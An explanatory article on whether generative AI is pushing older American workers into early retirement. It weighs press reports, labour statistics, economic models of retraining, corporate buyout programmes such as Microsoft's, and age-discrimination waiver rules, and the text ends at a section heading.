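# Is AI pushing older US workers into early retirement?

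## What the Wall Street Journal reported, and the terms needed to judge it

In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that some older American professionals were retiring earlier than planned because they did not want to adapt to artificial intelligence (AI) at work. The article, by Lauren Weber and Ray A. Smith, ran on page one of the 7 April print edition as "Workers Opt to Retire Amid Shift to AI", and online as "The Workers Opting to Retire Instead of Taking On AI". Until then, worry about AI and employment had centred mostly on young people, and the idea that AI might also shorten older workers' careers was fairly new.

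Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. It became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. AI exposure is a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform or speed up. It does not measure whether AI replaces or helps the people in that occupation.

Three questions need separate answers: whether AI is causing any older workers to retire early, how many, and whether they leave by choice. Evidence that answers one often does little to answer the others. The number could be a few hundred or a few hundred thousand, and some people who call themselves retired may have lost their jobs first.

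### What the article contained

The article centered on interviews with professionals who had decided to leave. One was a 68-year-old content strategist for a hospital system. Weber said in a radio interview, Marketplace's *One way to avoid AI altogether?* (2026), that the strategist had already worked through desktop publishing and the arrival of the internet and did not want another such change.

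Alongside the interviews, Weber and Smith reported that 37.2% of Americans aged 55 and over were working or looking for work, the lowest share in more than 20 years. They cited three surveys by AARP (a membership organisation for older Americans), the Pew Research Center (a polling institute) and ManpowerGroup (a staffing company). They also quoted Robert Laura, co-founder of the Retirement Coaches Association, and the economist Gad Levanon.

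The interviews are good evidence that some people retire because of AI, since there is little reason to doubt their accounts of why they quit. However, someone with several reasons may emphasize the most topical one. The 37.2% figure covers everyone aged 55 and over, whatever their reasons for working or not working, so on its own it cannot show what AI contributed. As the Journal reported them, none of the three surveys measured retirement because of AI.

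Weber and Smith gave no count of AI-related retirements, and they attributed some of the decline in participation to rising home and stock wealth. In a radio interview, Weber was asked whether older people always leave the workforce when a big new technology arrives. She guessed that participation rose after the early 1990s more because of better health and longer lives than because of anything in the workplace. But she thought AI was arriving much faster than the internet had.

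*Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, a brief from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, cites the Journal article as an example of "anecdotal evidence" and examines whether hard data support the idea. The brief's author, the economist Geoffrey Sanzenbacher, wrote in a MarketWatch column, *AI May Force These Workers to Retire Earlier Than Planned*, that the Journal's headline was part of what prompted the study. Both of the Journal's headlines describe workers as *opting* to retire, whereas the brief says they may leave voluntarily, to avoid learning a new technology, or involuntarily, because they lose their jobs.

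### How the claim grew in the retelling

Other outlets soon picked up the story, and some made stronger claims than Weber and Smith had. The Independent, a British news outlet, called the 37.2% a "record low", but the rate was lower in the early 1990s, as Stephanie Hughes, who interviewed Weber for Marketplace, pointed out. The error matters because readers who see a record low may look for an unprecedented cause, and generative AI is the obvious candidate. A new technology isn't needed to explain a rate this low, since it was even lower some 35 years ago.

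10News' *New tech, new choices*, a television report, made a different error when it said that workers aged 55 and over were about 37% of the workforce. That figure is their participation rate, which is the share of all people aged 55 and over who are in the labour force, meaning they work or are looking for work. In a town with 1,000 residents aged 55 and over, of whom 372 are in the labour force, the older group's participation rate is 37.2%. If 1,200 younger residents are also in the labour force, older people make up 372 of its 1,572 members, or about 24%. The two numbers can move in opposite directions. To its credit, the same report told viewers that nobody has an exact count of retirements tied to AI.

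The trade press went further on causes. *AI fatigue triggers early retirement for older professionals*, from the technology outlet Techstrong, cited unnamed "experts" who see the push toward AI as "a primary psychological catalyst for the decline". Laura then makes the narrower point that AI challenges people's expertise and autonomy, and that some of them then opt out. This motive is plausible, but the remark doesn't indicate how many people share it, so it cannot explain a national rate.

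By July, a Fortune headline had attributed an increase in early retirement among tech workers to their not wanting to deal with AI-related changes. The article, Sasha Rogelberg's *More tech workers are retiring early* (2026), contains no count of retirements in the technology industry. Its evidence is one retiree, who was already planning to leave and gave several reasons, and the impressions of financial advisers and Craig Copeland, a researcher at the Employee Benefit Research Institute. One adviser dated the increase among his clients to the start of the pandemic, well before ChatGPT. Copeland said workplace change had led more tech workers to leave in the last several years. He is better placed than most to notice, but a count would still be useful.

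Even Sanzenbacher's column has a headline about retiring, although the study it is based on counted every kind of exit from work and found the clearest increase in moves to unemployment.

Not everyone inflated the claim. Axios' *Fewer and fewer older Americans are working* (2026), published three days after the Journal's print edition, mentioned workers who left to avoid AI but called their departures minor compared with the ageing of the population.

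### Employed, unemployed, out of the labour force, retired

The official figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), for which Census Bureau staff interview people in about 60,000 households every month. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, interviewers ask a fixed series of questions about what each person did in a particular week, and a computer program, not the respondent, determines the person's status from the answers.

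The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* sets out the rules. A person who did at least one hour of paid work in that week is employed. An unemployed person had no job, was available to start one, and made at least one active effort to find work in the previous four weeks, such as sending an application or calling an employer. (People waiting for recall from a temporary layoff also count.) Reading job advertisements is not enough. Everyone else is out of the labour force. The participation rate is then

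participation rate = (employed + unemployed) ÷ population × 100,

where the population leaves out people in prisons and nursing homes and members of the armed forces on active duty, but has no upper age limit. A healthy 90-year-old living at home is in the denominator of the 37.2%.

In the CPS, retired people are a subgroup of those out of the labour force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retirement Trends in United States, 2000-2022* (2022), they are people aged 50 or over who say they are retired and whose other answers confirm that they are neither working nor looking for work. A former police officer who draws a pension and works as a security guard therefore counts as employed, even if friends and family would call the officer retired.

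A hypothetical example shows how the categories relate. Ruth, 61, writes manuals for a software company that cuts her job in May 2025.

| Month | Ruth's situation | CPS status | In the labour force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Works 40 hours a week | Employed | Yes |
| June 2025 | Sends out applications and could start at once | Unemployed | Yes |
| November 2025 | Wants a job, but stopped applying in August because she thinks employers find her too old | Out of the labour force (a "discouraged worker") | No |
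| April 2026 | Says she is retired and is not looking | Out of the labour force, retired | No |
| June 2026 | Edits a manual for pay, three hours a week | Employed | Yes |

Ruth's layoff doesn't change the participation rate, which falls only when she stops looking for work months later. If AI put many older people out of work and most of them kept looking, unemployment would rise but the participation rate would stay at 37.2%. A fall in participation may include both people like Ruth, who didn't choose to leave their jobs, and people who left secure jobs because they disliked the new software.

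The CPS is poorly suited to telling these two groups apart. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does have categories for "job losers" and "job leavers", but they include only unemployed people, not retirees. The interview schedule adds to the difficulty, because a household is interviewed for four months in a row, left out for eight, and then interviewed for four more. If Ruth's household had entered the sample in January 2025, interviewers would have spoken to her from January to April 2025 and again from January to April 2026. A researcher comparing her two April interviews would see that she had a job one year and was retired the next, but would miss the layoff and the months of searching, which happened between the two rounds of interviews.

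None of the major questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for the monthly interview mentions technology, so a worker who retires to avoid AI gets the same code as one who retires to look after grandchildren. Researchers can therefore estimate AI's effect from these data only indirectly, for instance by comparing occupations with high and low AI exposure.

### Two meanings of "early"

The Journal's story uses "early retirement" to mean stopping work for good sooner than the person had planned. The term also commonly means stopping before some legal age. A retirement is often early in one sense but not the other. The 68-year-old content strategist was already old enough for a full Social Security pension, so his retirement can be early only relative to his own plans. Jennifer Kerns, the retiree in Rogelberg's article, left the software company GitHub at 60, which is early by any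 legal standard, but she had already been making plans to go.

Retiring sooner than planned is also common, with or without AI. Rogelberg cites a study by the insurer Allianz Life in which 42% of Americans retired earlier than they had intended, many of them for reasons outside their control. Copeland usually lists the worker's health as the first cause, followed by the need to care for a relative and then workplace changes. So a reporter who contacted retirees at random in 2026 would find many who had retired earlier than planned, and a few interviews cannot show whether AI has increased their number.

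Three legal ages matter in deciding when to retire. At 62, people can first claim a Social Security retirement pension, the federal benefit that most American workers earn through payroll taxes. At 65, most people become eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. Full retirement age, when people can claim the pension without a reduction, is 67 for those born in 1960 or later, 66 for those born between 1943 and 1954, and between 66 and 67 for those born from 1955 to 1959.

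The Social Security Administration's *At what age should I start receiving my Social Security retirement benefits?* puts the permanent reduction in monthly benefits for claiming early at up to 30%. A worker due $2,000 a month at 67 could get as little as $1,400 by claiming at 62. Waiting past 67 would raise that worker's benefit by as much as 8% a year until 70, according to the Social Security Administration's *Retirement Information for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2026). The monthly benefit at 70 would be about $2,480.

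Stopping work and claiming a pension are separate decisions. People can stop working, live on savings for some years and claim later, or they can claim while still working, subject to a limit on earnings before full retirement age. This is one reason counts of new pension claims are a poor guide to how many people have stopped working.

Health insurance may be the harder constraint for people in their late fifties and early sixties. Many Americans get it through an employer, and the Social Security Administration's *What Is The Best Age To Start Your Benefits?* warns that those who stop working may lose it, while most cannot join Medicare before 65. Someone who leaves at 60 faces two years without a Social Security retirement pension and five without Medicare, and must rely on savings, a spouse's insurance or anything the employer offers departing staff. A worker of the same age who dislikes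 AI just as much but lacks those resources will probably stay in the job or look for another, and neither choice will appear in the statistics as a retirement.

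## Economic theory: how AI could shorten or lengthen a career

Economic theory doesn't settle whether AI should make people retire earlier or later. In the Center for Retirement Research brief, Sanzenbacher describes three ways AI could change the length of a career. AI may take over so many of a job's tasks that the employer cuts the job (replacement). The pressure to learn AI may make a worker prefer to leave (avoidance, the subject of the Journal's story). Or AI may raise a worker's productivity and remove tedious tasks, which makes staying more attractive (extension).

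### A newsroom with ten editors

The brief's example is an editor of news articles. Generative AI can correct grammar, check facts and figures, and judge readability. The job also includes developing story ideas that suit an audience, which Sanzenbacher thinks may be harder for AI. Which of these tasks AI can do will change as it improves.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo separate two effects of automation. Machines replace people in some tasks, but they also make the product cheaper, which can increase demand for the tasks that people still do. In the usual example, cash machines made routine teller work so cheap that banks opened more branches, which needed tellers for other tasks.

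Suppose ten editors spend 60% of their time on checking, and AI cuts checking time by two-thirds. Each article then needs 40% less editing time. If the newsroom publishes as much as before, it needs only six editors. To keep all ten busy, it would have to publish two-thirds more. A site with a growing audience might do that, but a local paper that is losing readers probably won't.

All three outcomes can occur in the same newsroom. Out of ten editors, four may lose their jobs. Among the six whose jobs are safe, one may leave rather than work with AI, and another may put off retirement because AI now does the dull part of the job.

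Older workers don't always have to master a new tool for it to lengthen their careers. In AARP's *Is AI Causing More Early Retirements?*, the economist Péter Hudomiet recalls older professors who couldn't use computers but knew which research questions mattered, and teamed up with students who had the technical skills. An experienced editor could work with a younger colleague in the same way if the employer is willing to pay for both.

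In the *Automation and aging* model, automation pushes low-skilled older workers into retirement, while highly skilled ones work longer because their skills remain useful. This may not hold for generative AI, which can do many of the tasks in well-paid office jobs. In the Center for Retirement Research sample, workers aged 55 and over in occupations with above-median AI exposure earned $1,410 a week, compared with $869 for others that age.

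### When learning pays

Economists since Gary Becker and Yoram Ben-Porath in the 1960s have treated learning as an investment. The worker bears the cost now and collects a gain in each remaining year of work. Learning pays if

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)ⁿ > C,

where C is the cost, G the yearly gain, n the number of working years left, and r the discount rate, which makes later money count for less.

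Suppose a worker earns $1,410 a week, or $73,320 a year, and learning to do the job with AI takes 10 hours of unpaid study a week for 26 weeks. If the worker values that time at $35 an hour, roughly the hourly wage, the study costs $9,100. If the new skill raises pay by 5%, the worker gains $3,666 a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those gains are worth about $7,015 over two years and about $10,370 over three. So the gains exceed the cost only if the worker works for at least three more years.

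These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with the gain and the cost:

| Yearly gain in pay | Cost $4,550 (130 hours) | Cost $9,100 (260 hours) | Cost $18,200 (520 hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% ($1,466) | 4 years | 7 years | 16 years |
| 5% ($3,666) | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
| 10% ($7,332) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

*Whole years of further work needed before learning pays, at a 3% discount rate.*

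The discount rate matters much less. Even at 10%, the middle case still takes three years.

Whether learning to use AI is worthwhile near retirement therefore depends partly on how much study it requires. Learning to draft emails with a chatbot might take 20 hours, which would cost $700 and pay for itself in about ten weeks if it raised pay by 5%. Being close to retirement is a poor reason to refuse that training, unless AI changes most of the job or the worker expects no raise. Alexander Bick, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gave AARP the example of someone half a year from retirement. A 5% raise would bring that person about $1,800 before leaving, enough to justify around 50 hours of study.

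The calculation also assumes that the skill lasts. If new tools made it useless after two years, a worker of any age would get back only $7,015 in the middle case. Rapid change in AI could therefore weaken everyone's incentive to learn while narrowing the gap in that incentive between younger and older workers.

Evidence from a German pension reform suggests that people train more when they expect to work longer. Many women born in 1951 or earlier could draw a pension at 60, but the reform closed that option to women born from 1952 onwards, most of whom then had to wait until 63. *Working life and human capital investment* (Gohl, Haan and colleagues, 2021) studies about 30,000 employed women born in 1951 and 1952, and finds that the longer horizon raised participation in job training by 2.5 to 5 percentage points, a relative increase of about 20–30%. The reform didn't affect participation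 in courses unrelated to work.

This is good evidence for the theory, although the increase came from women with college degrees, and Gohl and colleagues found no significant effect for other women. Graduates are also more common in the American jobs most exposed to AI. The result also complicates research on AI and retirement, because it implies that plans to retire can cause people not to learn. If older workers who don't use AI retire sooner than those who do, some of them may have ignored AI because they already planned to leave.

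### From not learning to leaving

A worker who decides not to learn AI doesn't have to retire. In the example above, someone with two years left can skip the course, forgo the raise and keep earning $73,320. Deciding not to learn AI leads to retirement only if staying in the job without the new skill becomes unattractive.

Ahituv and Zeira (2004), in *Technical Progress and Early Retirement*, model this choice. An older worker can retrain, keep using the old technology, or retire. Let L be the working time the person has left, f the time that retraining takes, w the pay with the new technology, and b its productivity relative to the old one (1.1 means 10% more productive). Then

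- retraining brings in w × (L − f);
- keeping the old technology brings in w × L/b;
- retiring brings in no pay, but is worth h × S to the worker, where S is savings and h is the worker's taste for retirement.

The worker picks the largest of the three. Retraining is better than keeping the old technology if the retraining time, f, is at most L × (1 − 1/b), where L is the time left in the worker's career. With b at 1.1, a worker with five years left should accept up to about five and a half months of retraining, while a worker with one year left should accept only about 33 days.

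In the model, younger workers using the new technology produce more, which lowers the price of what all workers sell and reduces the earnings of those who keep the old technology. Ahituv and Zeira call the resulting push towards retirement the erosion effect. A bigger technological advance increases both retraining and retirement, because fewer people find it worthwhile to keep using the old technology. So even if more older workers are learning AI, more could also be retiring because of it.

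Technology can also delay retirement. When it advances in many industries at once, pay generally rises, which gives older workers whose skills are still useful a reason to stay longer. The theory therefore predicts more retirement in the industries that change fastest, but makes no firm prediction for the economy as a whole. Economists have tested for both effects with computers and earlier technologies.

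A salaried editor's pay rarely falls because colleagues have better software. The employer is more likely to make using AI a condition of keeping the job. A worker who refuses then loses the whole job rather than a 5% raise. The size of that loss depends on how much the worker wants to keep working.

Two hypothetical editors each earn $73,320 and must learn AI to keep their jobs, at a cost of $9,100. The first would retire only if her pay fell below $50,000, so keeping the job is worth $23,320 a year more to her than retiring. Even with one year left, that is about $22,640 after discounting, so she learns AI. The second would retire if his pay fell below $70,000, so keeping the job is worth only $3,320 a year more to him than retiring. With two years left, he would gain about $6,350 after discounting, which is less than the cost of learning, so he retires. He would have worked both years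 if his employer had not required him to learn AI.

An ultimatum can therefore turn most reluctant workers into learners and still push a few into retirement. The ones it pushes out are people who were already close to leaving. (A worker who refuses may also look for a job that doesn't involve AI, which shortens nobody's career if the search succeeds.)

### What the sum leaves out

Besides the financial cost of retraining, workers may dislike the studying or the changed job. A longer career can make up for the studying, which happens once, but a dislike of the changed job lasts as long as the job does. If an editor would give up $4,000 a year to avoid working with AI, a 5% raise of $3,666 isn't enough, however many years remain. The dislike may come from a loss of autonomy, for example when an editor who used to decide how a story should read now corrects drafts from a machine. It may also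 come from ethical objections, such as a belief that AI companies took writers' work without permission. A 35-year-old may dislike the changed job just as strongly, but usually can't afford to retire over it.

*Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (Nayak, Gautam and Varanasi, 2026) reports similar worries from interviews with 21 professionals in India, aged 57 on average. All were in or moving into "bridge employment", paid work between a main career and full retirement. They feared that AI would erode their professional standing and force them to compete with younger workers. However, they responded mainly by adapting, for instance by marking off the parts of a project where their own judgement counted. The study selected people who wanted to keep working, so it can show that these pressures are real but not how often they lead someone to retire.

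Savings determine who can act on such feelings. In Ahituv and Zeira's model, retirement is worth more to people with larger savings because they can enjoy it in greater comfort. The same irritation with AI might therefore end a career after a stock market boom but not after a crash. This makes it hard to divide retirements between AI and the wealth effect, the other cause that Weber and Smith mentioned, because a person may not have retired without both the annoyance and the money.

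Health insurance, by contrast, gives workers under 65 a reason to keep working, because they are mostly too young for Medicare. According to *How Will the Loss of Enhanced Premium Tax Credits Affect Older Adults?* by KFF, a health research organisation, only 27% of large firms that offered health benefits in 2025 covered any of their retirees under 65. Many other early retirees must buy their own policies under the Affordable Care Act. KFF estimates that average premium payments for subsidised customers more than doubled in 2026, after a temporary increase in the subsidies ended.

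Suppose the editor who was ready to retire would have to pay $12,000 a year for insurance if he retired. Keeping the job is then worth $15,320 a year to him instead of $3,320, and learning AI is worthwhile even if he plans to work only one more year. If avoidance is common, it should be most visible among people who are over 65, have a spouse with family coverage, or have a former employer that insures its retirees.

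### Why employers may not train older workers

An employer who pays for training gets the money back only while the worker stays. Suppose the employer bears the whole $9,100, AI raises the value of the editor's work by 10% of salary, and half of that goes to the editor as a raise. The employer keeps $3,666 a year, so it needs the editor to stay for three years, the same as in the worker's own calculation. But the employer usually doesn't know when the editor plans to retire, and may guess from age. A 60-year-old who intends to work until 70 could miss out on training because others leave at 62.

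This reasoning fits figures from *Staying in the game* (Zakrzewska, 2025), a chapter of the OECD's annual report on employment in mostly rich countries. About 35% of employed people aged 30–44 had received training in the previous year that their employer at least partly paid for, compared with 29% of those aged 55–59 and 25% of those aged 60–65. The decline is partly due to people's own interest in training, which also falls with age. Around 60% of people aged 25–44 wanted to train, compared with 37% of those aged 60–65.

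A good counterargument is that young workers leave too. Zakrzewska reports that 17% of workers under 30 change jobs each year, compared with 6% of those aged 45–64. If those rates held, about 57% of the younger group and 83% of the older group would still be in the same job after three years, leaving retirement aside. So a 58-year-old who plans to work until 65 may well be a safer investment than a 28-year-old.

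Employers may also misjudge how well older people learn. They expect applicants aged 45 and over to be less willing to try new technologies, and Zakrzewska warns that both employers and older workers may underestimate the benefits of training. She notes that the evidence that older people do worse on tests after training comes only from software courses. AI tools are software, so this evidence may apply to them.

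An editor who gets no training falls behind and is more likely to lose their job when the employer next cuts staff. Ahituv and Zeira treat retirement as the worker's decision to keep their model simple, but they acknowledge that the employer often makes it, and that an older worker who loses a job usually retires "after some futile search for a new job". Having few working years left can therefore lead to voluntary or forced retirement, and theory alone can't tell us whether workers are choosing to retire.

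### What each route should look like in the data

Replacement, avoidance and extension should affect employment statistics differently. The table shows how each would change the gap between older workers in jobs more exposed to AI and those in less exposed jobs, compared with the gap before generative AI spread.

| Route | Moves from work to unemployment | Moves from work to retirement | All exits from work |
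| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement | Rise | Rise, often after a period of job search | Rise |
| Avoidance | Little change | Rise, directly from a job | Rise |
| Extension | Little change | Fall | Fall |

*Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models workers who lose their jobs to automation and then either retrain or give up looking. In its main numerical example, older workers complete retraining at 60% of the rate of younger ones and give up more readily. If, for example, 20% of the younger people still searching retrained successfully in each period and 2% gave up, about 9% of the younger group would eventually leave the labour force for good. If the rates for older people were 12% and 5%, about 29% of the older group would leave.

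These rates are assumptions, not estimates of AI's actual effects. Under them, many older people caught in a wave of layoffs would move from unemployed to retired within a few years, like Ruth in the earlier example. A researcher who looked only then could mistake replacement for avoidance. Levy Yeyati adds that early job losses could fall mostly on the young while permanent exits remain concentrated among the old.

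These routes can also offset each other. If three editors lose their jobs to AI and three others postpone retirement because of it, the total number of exits doesn't change, though AI has altered six careers. In Sanzenbacher's study, moves into unemployment rose while self-reported retirement barely changed. That pattern fits replacement better than avoidance, but later retirements by other workers could hide some avoidance.

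## Case reports: workers who left and employers that cut jobs

The three retirees in Weber and Smith's article had different objections to AI.

Luke Michel, a 68-year-old content strategist at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, accepted a retirement offer from the institute. He didn't want to learn another set of skills so late in his career to use AI at work, though he does use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to study Spanish.

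Terry Grimm, 65, objected to the workload. After another company took over Grimm's employer, keeping up required 20 hours of study a week on top of a 40-hour job. A 60-hour week would make many 65-year-olds leave, whatever they had to study. The takeover may have mattered as much as AI.

Jennifer Kerns, who left GitHub at 60, told the Journal that she disliked how companies train AI and what it does to people's thinking. She left once the shares promised as part of her pay were hers to keep. Three months later she gave Rogelberg a longer list of reasons: nearly all the managers above her had left within a couple of years, her youngest child was about to become too old for the family's health insurance, and AI had become the company's "sole focus". She said that AI "offends" her, though she could have learned the tools and wasn't afraid of losing her job to them.

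Kerns gave different reasons for the same decision in two interviews. The other retirees probably also had reasons that weren't published.

An employer might have kept Grimm by offering paid study time, but that would not have helped Kerns, who wanted a job without AI. Michel might have left Dana-Farber whatever it did about training, because he already had an offer.

All three also had some means to leave. Michel was past full retirement age, and Grimm was old enough for Medicare, though not yet for an unreduced pension. Kerns was too young for Medicare or an unreduced pension, but she had her stock.

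### Workers who had not planned to retire

In some later cases, the employer raised the idea of retiring. The Seattle Times' *Older tech workers are tapping out early. Here’s what that looks like* (2026) describes Steve Otteson, a 55-year-old software engineer who had worked at Microsoft for almost three decades. He expected to stay a few more years, until the company offered him nine months' pay to quit. Marisela Cerda, a customer experience manager at Microsoft, received an offer under the same programme at 47. According to the news site Index.vn, she hadn't been thinking about retirement, and the offer made her more aware of how her age might affect her in the job market. AI may have influenced Microsoft's decision to make the offers, but neither Otteson nor Cerda had been looking for a way to avoid AI.

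TechNews' *擁抱新工具還是提早退休？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a June article in Business Insider, describes senior office workers as torn between keeping up with AI and leaving early. It also describes Keith Hayden, a 53-year-old software engineer who instead began looking for a job in autumn 2025.

*‘Not a squeak’* (2025), a news story, describes experienced tech workers who were looking for work after layoffs. Age may be part of their difficulty, but Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, said in the story that hiring was difficult for everyone, from new graduates to experienced workers. A long job search at 55 is therefore weak evidence that age hurt the worker's chances, and even weaker evidence that AI did.

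People who stay in their jobs get much less coverage, because newspapers have little reason to profile a 58-year-old who took a training course and went back to work. Almost 70% of the Microsoft employees eligible for the retirement offer didn't take it. Some may like working with AI, some may dislike it but need the salary, and others may just enjoy their jobs.

### How a voluntary retirement offer works

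In a voluntary retirement offer, an employer promises money or benefits to staff who agree to retire by a set date. The employer decides who is eligible, estimates how many people will accept, and records the expected cost in its accounts. Eligible workers then receive the terms and have a few weeks to decide. If too few accept, the employer can still lay people off.

In April 2026, Microsoft announced the first such programme in its 51-year history. US employees at senior director level and below were eligible if their age plus years of service came to at least 70 and they were not on sales incentive plans. HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce* gives the example of a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company. About 8,750 people qualified, or 7% of Microsoft's US staff.

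The rule depends on when people joined as well as how old they are. Someone hired at age *h* who never left becomes eligible at (70 + *h*)/2:

| Age when hired | Age when eligible |
| --- | --- |
| 22 | 46 |
| 30 | 50 |
| 40 | 55 |
| 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 65 |

The offer is open to a 47-year-old who joined straight from college but not to a 60-year-old who joined at 55. Some employees in their late 40s disliked hearing that they qualified for "retirement", according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Anyone who took the offer at 47 and stopped working would be too young to count as retired in the CPS.

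GeekWire reported from an internal summary that the cash payment ranged from 8 to 39 weeks of base pay, depending on seniority and length of service. Unvested stock continued to vest for six months after departure, or 12 months for people with at least 24 years at the company, and some long-serving staff could have all of it vest on the original schedule. Participants could also stay on Microsoft's health plan for up to five years. Microsoft paid for the first year, and participants then paid the standard rates for former employees.

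Five years of health coverage would last a 60-year-old until Medicare eligibility at 65, but it would cover only half of the ten years that Otteson, at 55, has to wait. Given the price of individual insurance, the coverage may be worth more to some workers than the cash.

Nothing in the terms appeared to stop a Microsoft "retiree" from starting a job at another company the following week. Robert Laura, the retirement coach the Journal quoted, told Rogelberg that people often retire from their main career and then find other work they enjoy for less money. The number who accept an offer therefore overstates how many have stopped working.

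Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, told staff in July that more than 30% of those eligible had accepted, which is about 2,600 people or slightly more. She added in *The latest in our company transformation* that the company would keep exploring similar approaches. Microsoft had expected the programme to cost $900 million. If its forecast of uptake was about right, that is roughly $340,000 per person, enough to tempt people to leave whatever they think of AI.

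Microsoft's next offer, in October, was much broader. *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* (John, 2026) reports that it covered up to 60,000 employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and India, and that the company expected fewer than 5% to accept. *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it had no age or service requirement and that the package matched the company's standard severance.

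Uptake of 5% would be a sixth of the spring rate, although AI was at least as prominent at Microsoft in October as in April. The difference more likely comes from the terms of the two offers and how close the eligible staff were to retirement. High uptake among long-serving staff is therefore weak evidence of how they feel about AI.

### Why employers make these offers

The economist Gad Levanon told the Journal that retirements reduce how many people a firm has to dismiss. Microsoft's experience supports this. In July 2026 it cut about 4,800 jobs, 2.1% of its workforce, compared with nearly 4% in July 2025. *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* (Barth, 2026) cites Business Insider reporting that the 2026 round was smaller partly because of the retirement programme.

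If each of the 2,600 retirements prevented one dismissal, Microsoft would have cut about 7,400 jobs, or 3.2% of its workforce, without the programme. The programme would then account for more than half of the difference from the year before. The true effect was probably smaller, because the July cuts fell mostly on the commercial and Xbox divisions, and the retirement of a Windows engineer doesn't necessarily save a job at Xbox. Some of the 2,600 would also have retired in 2026 without an offer.

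Fortune (2026) mentions two other reasons for employers to prefer offers to layoffs, a lower risk of lawsuits and less damage to morale. Kevin Estes, a financial adviser in Seattle, told Rogelberg that the aim is to save money, because veteran employees earn more than the entry-level workers who might replace them.

None of these reasons requires AI. In August 2026, Disney offered early retirement to US executives with at least 10 years' service, before making compulsory cuts. In *Disney offers voluntary early retirement packages to longtime executives amid restructuring push*, Revell (2026) attributes the offer to restructuring and cost cuts. Many readers would have attributed the same offer to AI if an AI company had made it.

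Google's programme has a clearer connection to AI. Mion (2026), in *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*, reports that the company extended its voluntary exit packages to Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland as heavy AI spending weighed on its parent company's share price. The offers exclude Google Cloud and the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of a Reuters report (*Reuters*, 2026). Google seems to be choosing by business priority rather than age, so some younger workers may get offers that older workers at DeepMind don't.

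### Layoffs linked to AI

A company may cut jobs because AI software now does the work, or because it needs money for AI data centres. News reports often call both "AI layoffs", but the two kinds of cuts affect different people.

Meta's cuts in April 2026 seem to have been driven more by its spending. The company planned to lay off about 8,000 people, 10% of its staff, and leave another 6,000 positions unfilled. Janelle Gale, its head of human resources, wrote in a memo quoted by Fortune (2026) that the layoffs would help "offset the other investments we're making". Microsoft was under similar pressure because it planned to spend more than $40 billion in a single quarter, mostly on data centres and AI infrastructure. The $900 million for its retirement programme was equal to about one day's revenue.

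Other companies say that AI tools let smaller teams accomplish more (Small, 2026, *For the First Time, Microsoft Is Offering Voluntary Retirement*). The article also lists large cuts at Amazon, which eliminated about 30,000 jobs in two rounds, the first in October 2025, and at the financial technology company Block, which cut 40% of its staff. Oracle, which sells database software and cloud computing, also laid people off in spring 2026 (Shein, 2026, *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Retirement Buyouts to Thousands of Employees*).

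Coleman, by contrast, wrote that the jobs Microsoft cut in July were "not being replaced by AI", although she said AI could now automate some everyday tasks. I give this denial some weight because Microsoft sells AI tools and could benefit from a reputation for saving labour with them. But a manager writing to worried employees also has a reason to play down the threat from AI.

Suppose a company dismisses a 60-year-old events manager to help pay for data centres. AI contributed to the loss of that job even if software can't do the manager's work. A study that compares occupations by AI exposure could miss the connection, because events management might have a low exposure score.

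Layoffs were also common before companies began blaming AI. The tracking site Layoffs.fyi counted nearly 265,000 tech workers laid off in 2023, nearly 153,000 in 2024 and more than 114,000 in 2025 through November. Fortune reported about 92,000 in 2026 by late April, a slightly faster pace than in 2023 if the counts are comparable.

Some of these cuts follow years of rapid hiring. Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told John that Microsoft grew from about 144,000 employees in 2019 to 228,000 in 2024. In June 2026, after large layoffs, it still had 223,000. The company must have hired many people while dismissing others, so it shrank by less than the layoff totals suggest.

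These totals don't include workers' ages. A company that cuts 10% of its staff might dismiss mostly long-time employees, mostly recent hires or an even mix, with different implications for early retirement. When Sanzenbacher began his study, he had only "anecdotes" to suggest that some tech layoffs were hitting older workers.

### Signing away an age-discrimination claim

US employers commonly ask people who accept a retirement or severance package to sign a waiver, which is a promise not to sue the company over certain matters. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. It allows employers to offer early retirement to older staff, provided that accepting is voluntary. (Everyone who met Microsoft's age-and-service rule was over 40.)

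The Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990 sets minimum conditions for a waiver of age claims. The employer must:

- write the waiver in language that the workers can understand, and refer specifically to their rights under the age-discrimination law;
- leave out claims that arise after the worker signs;
- offer something of value beyond what the worker is already owed;
- advise the worker in writing to consult a lawyer;
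- allow at least 45 days to consider a group offer, or 21 days for an individual one, and another seven days to revoke the agreement after signing.

In a group programme, the employer must also explain who was eligible and list the job titles and ages of everyone it selected or made eligible. It must also list the ages of people in the same job category or unit whom it left out. A worker can then see, for instance, that a team lost six of its seven members over 55 but only one of ten under 40.

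If the employer breaks these rules, the waiver doesn't block an age claim. The Supreme Court ruled in *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* (1998) that a worker can bring the claim without first returning the severance money. Even a valid waiver can't stop a worker from filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law.

Microsoft gave eligible staff 30 days to decide on the retirement offer. If the package required workers to waive age-discrimination claims, they must have had more than 30 days to consider the waiver.

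Anyone who collected the age lists from several large AI-linked layoffs could check whether employers had chosen older staff more often than younger colleagues in the same jobs, which is impossible with the layoff totals alone. But employers give the lists to the affected workers and don't have to publish them.

### Retiring under threat of a layoff

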